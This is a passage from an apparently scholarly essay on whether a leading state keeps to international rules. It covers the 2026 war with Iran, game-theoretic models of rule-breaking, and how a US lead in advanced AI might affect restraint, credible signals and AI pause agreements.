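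Despite their dispute, both expect more war among other states if the leading state withdraws. Wohlforth accepts that peace among the major powers depends partly on that state's choice to provide security, which his 1999 article had not fully explained. The peaceful record that Wohlforth described ended in 2012. Kupchan, in *Between Two Orders*, lists the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo among the signs that the old order is breaking down, though he blames broad shifts in power and technology more than American withdrawal.

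In his book, Monteiro recommends that the United States preserve the military status quo and make room for rising economies to grow. He argues that a rising power with nuclear weapons is already secure, so it has less reason to build forces that could challenge the leader around the world. If the leader tries to hold back its growth, it has more reason to build them. Changing trade rules to slow a challenger could therefore encourage the military challenge the leading state wants to avoid.

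### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strikes targeted political and military leaders and Iran's missile and nuclear programmes, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026). Trump also called on Iranians to take over their government. Two days before the attack, American and Iranian negotiators had finished a round of nuclear talks in Geneva and agreed to continue, as UniSC's *Neither preemptive nor legal, US‑Israeli strikes on Iran* recounts.

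Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) describes the US attack on Iran as a major step in unhinging the global order. It says the order's core principle is that no state may go to war to pursue its own national policy, and that a state needs a Security Council mandate to use force in the world's interest. The United States acted against that principle. But a state can break a rule without rejecting it, and American officials mostly defended the attack as self-defence, which the UN Charter allows.

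Their explanations conflicted, however. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, reports that Rubio at first seemed to offer a different reason, that Israel might attack on its own and Iran might then retaliate against American forces. He later backed away from this. On March 2 the White House sent Congress a report on the war that didn't mention an imminent attack. Many Western governments reacted mildly, which may weaken the rule even though the United States did not reject it.

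Two law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, suggested that the attack and the mild reaction to it reflected general dissatisfaction. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply published in Just Security, calls the attack a war of aggression that clearly violated the Charter. That legal judgment doesn't establish the motive, because a state may commit aggression whether or not it wants to change the law.

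The attempt to bring down Iran's government fits Monteiro's offensive dominance, since a friendly government would have changed Iran's alignment. His theory also did well as a forecast. In 2011, he thought the United States would probably oppose Iran's nuclear programme and use force if necessary. Iran was a weaker state with no great power to defend it, and none joined the war on its side. But a leading state that wanted only to preserve the status quo would also oppose an Iranian bomb, so the forecast didn't depend on American dissatisfaction with the order.

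Iran was not a challenger for world leadership either, so this was not the kind of preventive war that power transition theory describes. But Israel called the strikes preventive, and Powell's reasoning can still apply on a regional scale, because a nuclear weapon would have suddenly made Iran more powerful.

Powell also describes a different motive for such a war: deterring an enemy forever may cost more than trying to remove it. Suppose deterrence costs 5 a year. A government that values each year's costs at 95 percent of the previous year's will put the total at 100. A war costing 60 is cheaper if it is certain to end the threat. If the war has only an even chance of success, its expected cost is 110, because the government may still have to pay for deterrence afterwards. The war with Iran shows why the chance of failure matters. Six months after it began, Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six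 months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the nuclear programme was unresolved and that the war was draining American military stocks. Months later, Washington was still considering further strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*.

The clearest connection between the war and the order is the United States' exit from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Inspections under the deal had partly solved the commitment problem, and leaving it helped recreate the danger that American leaders later gave as a reason for war. The exit didn't make the war inevitable. Iran chose to enrich uranium far beyond the deal's limits, Israel had its own reasons to attack, and negotiations were still under way in February 2026.

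The war seems to have been mainly about Iran. Dissatisfaction with existing arrangements contributed to it through the earlier exit, and perhaps by making the administration more willing to act without the Security Council. We have no good evidence that changing the law on the use of force was one of the war's aims.

### Why the evidence is thin

Only two countries, Britain and the United States, have clearly led the international system in the past two centuries, which is too few for a statistical comparison of satisfied and dissatisfied leaders. Rauch's table has eight cases, but there was only one completed transition in those two centuries, from Britain to the United States.

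Scholars can find more cases by counting other shifts among great powers, but their results depend on what they count. Can and Chan cite Graham Allison's finding that 12 of 16 such shifts led to war. Lebow and Valentino count few transitions and find most of them peaceful. Neither count measures how satisfied the leading states were.

Much of the existing research can't show whether a dissatisfied leading state makes war more likely, because its alliance-based measures always classify the leading state as satisfied. The data therefore contain no dissatisfied leading states to compare with satisfied ones.

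American withdrawals from international institutions vary over time, so they can serve as a rough measure of dissatisfaction. But the three presidential terms with the most withdrawals in the ExitUS data had very different records of war. Clinton went to war over Kosovo in his second term and Bush invaded Afghanistan and Iraq in his first, while Trump started no new war between states in his first.

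## Whether a state far ahead in AI would keep to existing arrangements

The leads discussed so far grew or shrank over years and came mainly from wealth and armed forces. Artificial intelligence might produce a larger lead in less time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what could follow if the United States were the first to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. The country might use such systems to design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or manipulate politics abroad. A small lead could also widen, because AI helps researchers build better AI.

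Such a lead would weaken the usual reasons for keeping the rules. The unilateral payoff (p) in the compliance condition would rise, and other states would be less able to punish a breach. The leading state could also lose its reason for self-binding, because a state that never expects to decline does not need rules to protect it later. In the extreme case, the state would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could secure the outcomes it wants and keep that position indefinitely.

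### The arrangements at stake

The UN Charter bans the use of force, and international law also bars coercive interference in other states' affairs. A government that could shut down a rival's power grid or sway its elections without sending soldiers would find it easier to break these rules and to deny having done so.

Nuclear deterrence depends more on weapons than on rules. Each side refrains from attacking because the other could still strike back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike. If AI could locate hidden submarines and missile launchers, or help to shoot down nearly every missile, it would end this arrangement without breaking a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is no longer in force, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian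 nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

Trade rules constrain a leading state only while it wants what other countries sell or fears losing them as customers. A country that used AI to do much of the work it now buys from abroad would lose less in a trade war. If it also controlled AI services that everyone else needed, it could bargain with each partner separately, as leading states do in Carvalho and colleagues' power-based system.

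No treaty yet limits the development of advanced AI. The leading state might accept one and stay in it, because a limit that stopped every country at its present level would preserve the leader's position. A state's lead in AI could therefore give it reason both to oppose older rules and to support a new one.

### How long the lead would have to last

Take the earlier example again, with c = 10, d = 14 and δ = 0.9, and suppose AI raises the leading state's unilateral payoff to 12 while its lead lasts. Afterwards it gets 6, because other states have caught up and no longer trust it. If the lead lasts T periods after the breach, breaking the rules is worth

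122 − 54 × 0.9^T,

and keeping them is worth 100. The last column of the table shows what happens if other states are less able to punish the leader, so that it gets 8 afterwards instead of 6.

| Periods the lead lasts | Value of breaking the rules if the state gets 6 afterwards | Value if it gets 8 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 90.1 | 100.7 |
| 8 | 98.8 | 106.5 |
| 9 | 101.1 | 108.1 |
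| 20 | 115.4 | 117.6 |
| Forever | 122 | 122 |

With 6 afterwards, breaking the rules pays only if the lead lasts nine periods or more. With 8, five periods are enough.

If a period is a year, a lead of a few months is much too short to make breaking the rules worthwhile. But a short lead could still be dangerous if the state could use it to make its position permanent. Suppose the lead will last one year unless the state locks it in. Success is worth 122 and failure 73.4, so the state does better by breaking the rules if its chance of success is above about 55 percent. It would need a higher chance if a failed attempt might also start a war. The length of today's lead therefore matters less than whether a state could turn it into a decisive advantage before others caught up.

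### Why other states might not believe a promise

Rival governments would have to act before they knew how the leading state would behave. Patell and Guest apply Powell's argument about shifting power to this case. Other governments might fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", and might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest want the United States to consider restraint in its own interest, since a war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if the United States won.

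A promise of restraint faces what has been called the power shift problem. A government's present conduct is a poor guide to what it would do once other states could no longer constrain it, and a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today might look trivial after AI had greatly enlarged the economy. The promise also faces a type shift problem, because the government's aims can change. Voters can elect a new president, and a president who sincerely opposed domination might find it more attractive once it became easy.

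Public pledges suffer from both problems. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to protect its reputation, since it might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough. A record of restraint makes a pledge more believable, so a government that has recently abandoned many agreements will find it harder to make a credible one.

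### Four ways to make a promise costly

A state can try to show that it means what it says by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek and test them in a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader chooses a signal, then the rival attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage and then decides whether to use it.

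Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. Dominating the rival is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival would lose 100 if dominated.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Result with these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Works if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a foreign base | Cannot reveal a restrained leader |
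| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | Cannot reveal a restrained leader |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | Works if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk costs fail to show restraint because an aggressive leader has more to gain from preventing an attack. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 70 because it would also gain 50 from domination afterward. The aggressive leader can therefore match any loss that a restrained leader is willing to accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

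A pledge with a penalty of 30 also fails. An aggressive leader would make the pledge, wait for its advantage, and still come out 20 ahead after the penalty. With a penalty of 50 or more, even an aggressive leader does no better by breaking its word, so the rival can wait without knowing which kind of leader it faces. In the basic game, the rival can never tell the two kinds apart by their pledges, because an aggressive leader would always copy a restrained one. The appendices prove one exception. An aggressive leader may refuse to make the pledge if it fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears war, and if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination plus the losses from war, which total 70 here.

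In the game, the leader chooses how large the penalty will be. In practice, other states would have to impose it, and by then they might be too weak. A deposit partly avoids this problem because the leader hands it over in advance.

The last appendix considers the chance that a restrained leader later turns aggressive. The rival waits only if that chance is no greater than what it would lose from war divided by what it would lose from being dominated, which is 20 percent in the example. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, the promise can reassure the rival for four years, when the total risk is 18.5 percent, but not for five, when it is 22.6 percent. The appendix does not spell out that a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive leader today would also stop one that became aggressive later. The change is therefore dangerous only if the new leader values domination at more than the penalty.

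The game also describes the hardest case, in which the rival is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest consider it more realistic that the rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would gain it, and whether the United States would use it for trampling. If the rival puts each of these at 50 percent and treats them as independent, it sees a 12.5 percent risk of trampling. It would attack only at 20 percent, so it waits even without a promise. If it is certain of the first two, the risk is 50 percent, and the United States has to do much more to prevent an attack.

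### Making an attack harder or impossible

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. For example, the government could appoint officials with a record of caution and ask companies to write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could also take more control over the use of force.

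Existing American law shows how much work the last of these would take. A president who uses force without approval has to report it to Congress within 48 hours and generally stop within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. A reform bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

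A stronger promise would remove the option of attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American AI systems might lack the abilities needed for trampling, or refuse to use them whoever asked. The difficulties are serious:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a system's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.
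- Other countries would need proof that no secret system existed, which could mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States.
- A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons.
- Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee.

The same guarantee could apply to weapons. An "active shield" would fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. A missile that disabled itself when it crossed a certain border would be simpler, because it would need to track only its own location.

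The United States could also keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But an attack might gain the United States far more than the chips were worth, and an aggressive state might seize them before the host could destroy them. A third idea is a switch that would cut the power to military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike, though a false alarm could be disastrous. Patell and Guest compare the switch to the Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

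Better hardware might make some of these promises easier to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors who tested one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The technology may need several more years of work, and it would not cover ordinary chips in a secret data centre.

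Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept the most drastic measures today. The leading state would also have to adopt them before it gained its advantage, because it would have little reason to afterwards. But while that advantage still looks distant, the danger may seem too remote to justify the sacrifice.

### When to leave an agreement on AI

An agreement to limit AI would bind the leader's rivals as well as the leader. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used to train any one AI system. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, since data and methods would still improve. He also assumes that the United States is about 7 months ahead of China, that some countries don't join the agreement, and that no member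 can shut down another's AI. Under these assumptions, the main reason to comply is that a breach would damage a state's reputation.

Finke examined earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave. They do not define what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

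A member could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. This notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

A leader that simply expected to do better alone could also use the withdrawal clause. George W. Bush invoked a similarly worded clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If the leader were seven months ahead, the other members would have four months' warning but would start well behind. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country could catch up. But without a way to withdraw, a government that changed its mind about the risks would be more likely to break the treaty.

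### How computing power shortens an agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a stricter agreement, in which a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed.

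A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each month the follower closes a fraction b of the remaining gap by copying, and a fixed amount a by its own research. It closes a gap of G in

ln(1 + bG/a)/b

months. If b is 0.13 and copying at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, this is about 12 months.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower cheats, the more computing power it has for its own research and the faster it catches up. The leader then has less time to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems looks the same.

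Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. Let m be the rate at which inspectors detect cheating, per month, and w the time available to respond. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw), so a country complies if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

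which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m cannot exceed 0.0556. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up, in months | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
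| 0 | 12.00 | 1.638 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.299 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.044 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.699 | No, because racing pays 1.0 |

In Gan's model, cooperation could last until month 18.9. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, but doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting. All of these dates are well short of Finke's five years, though the two are not directly comparable because his treaty would cap training and leave the most advanced AI free to improve. In Gan's model, a treaty that also slowed the growth in chips would last longer.

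The dates depend heavily on the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that a follower gains something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In the main scenario, however, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the final stage of AI first.

### Would the leader want a limit?

Gan finds that agreements are hardest to sustain between near equals. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.89 months the agreement requires. A clear lead gives the leader time to respond, but it can also make the follower harder to satisfy. If both sides expect the leader to win 60 percent of the control in a race, rather than half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the limit falls to month 2.9.

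The leader is easier to satisfy in this model because a pause preserves its larger share and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everything it has. This depends on the leader believing that racing makes a catastrophe more likely. Gan puts the risk at 40 percent if both countries race and 10 percent if both pause. If a government thought the risk was 10 percent in every case, its gain from cooperation would fall from 1.5 to 0.6 and it would be more tempted to cheat. By Gan's formula, the agreement would then need a response time of about 49 months, which neither country has.

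*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They are most likely to race when they are close together. A state with a large lead may pause even while its rival races, because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway. At that level of risk, even a state certain to win would expect more harm than benefit from racing if it thought a catastrophe was more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning was good.

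American policy does not yet fit this picture of a cautious leader. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump compared fears about AI to what he calls hoaxes, including global warming. A president who discounts the risk has little reason to accept a limit, even if the country has a large lead.

### Doubts about a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage may be impossible. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military power would have to improve very suddenly, since other states could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. AI would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. This second condition is demanding because even a small failure could kill millions of people. If a rival launched 300 warheads and American attacks and defences stopped 99 percent, three would still get through.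 Patell and Guest also stress how many technical conditions would have to hold, and cite forthcoming work that finds such an advantage unlikely.

The current lead is also short. Finke uses an estimate of seven months, close to the six months in Gan's scenario. That is the gap between AI models, and a military needs more time to turn a better model into weapons, train people to use them and trust the results. A follower can copy much of what the leader does in the meantime. The lead would produce a lasting advantage only if progress became so fast that seven months made an enormous difference, as people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly predict.

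The leading state also depends on others to build its AI, so it is still vulnerable to punishment. American companies buy most of their advanced chips from factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Netherlands. The truce over rare earths showed that the United States also has to bargain with China for materials. In *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House celebrated a Chinese commitment to remove export controls on these minerals and to stop retaliating against American chip companies.

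AI could reduce this dependence on foreign suppliers by designing substitutes and automating factories. Beckley already counts automation among the reasons the United States needs other countries less. But new mines and chip plants take years to build. Unless AI greatly shortened that time, a leading state would still need its suppliers during the months when its lead was most valuable. Foreign customers also help pay for the data centres, and allies provide sites for them.

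These objections are stronger against a sudden bid for world domination than against a state breaking selected rules. The United States did not need a decisive advantage to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or raise tariffs on its allies, and a modest AI lead could help a state withstand the consequences of more such acts.

### What the United States and China have said

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It still wanted American officials to work with allies inside those bodies against Chinese influence, and it did not call for a general withdrawal.

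China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed both using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and forming exclusive groups that hold back AI development in other countries. In July 2025 China published an action plan that gave the United Nations a central role and proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South (Asia Times, 2026).

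The United States and China have made a few narrow agreements on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

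Trump set a limit on this cooperation as soon as the summit ended, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In early October he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

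Trump's remark in September is the most direct evidence that a lead in AI can make a government less willing to cooperate, because he gave the lead as his reason. But he was talking about cooperation on AI, and a state can refuse to share its AI while still respecting borders and trade rules. The agreements are weak evidence that a leading state would still cooperate, since talks require little of a state and a promise to keep humans involved would not stop a human from ordering an attack.

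The governments that hold these positions are also only months apart in AI. Neither has faced a choice about a decisive advantage, and other people may be in office if one does. China supports international rules, as we would expect of a country that is behind, since such rules would restrain the United States most. That does not prove that China would abandon them if it took the lead. When it tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and that is still its official policy now that it has several hundred warheads. But China has never had the largest nuclear arsenal, and Katzke and Futerman note that its recent build-up has raised doubts about the policy.
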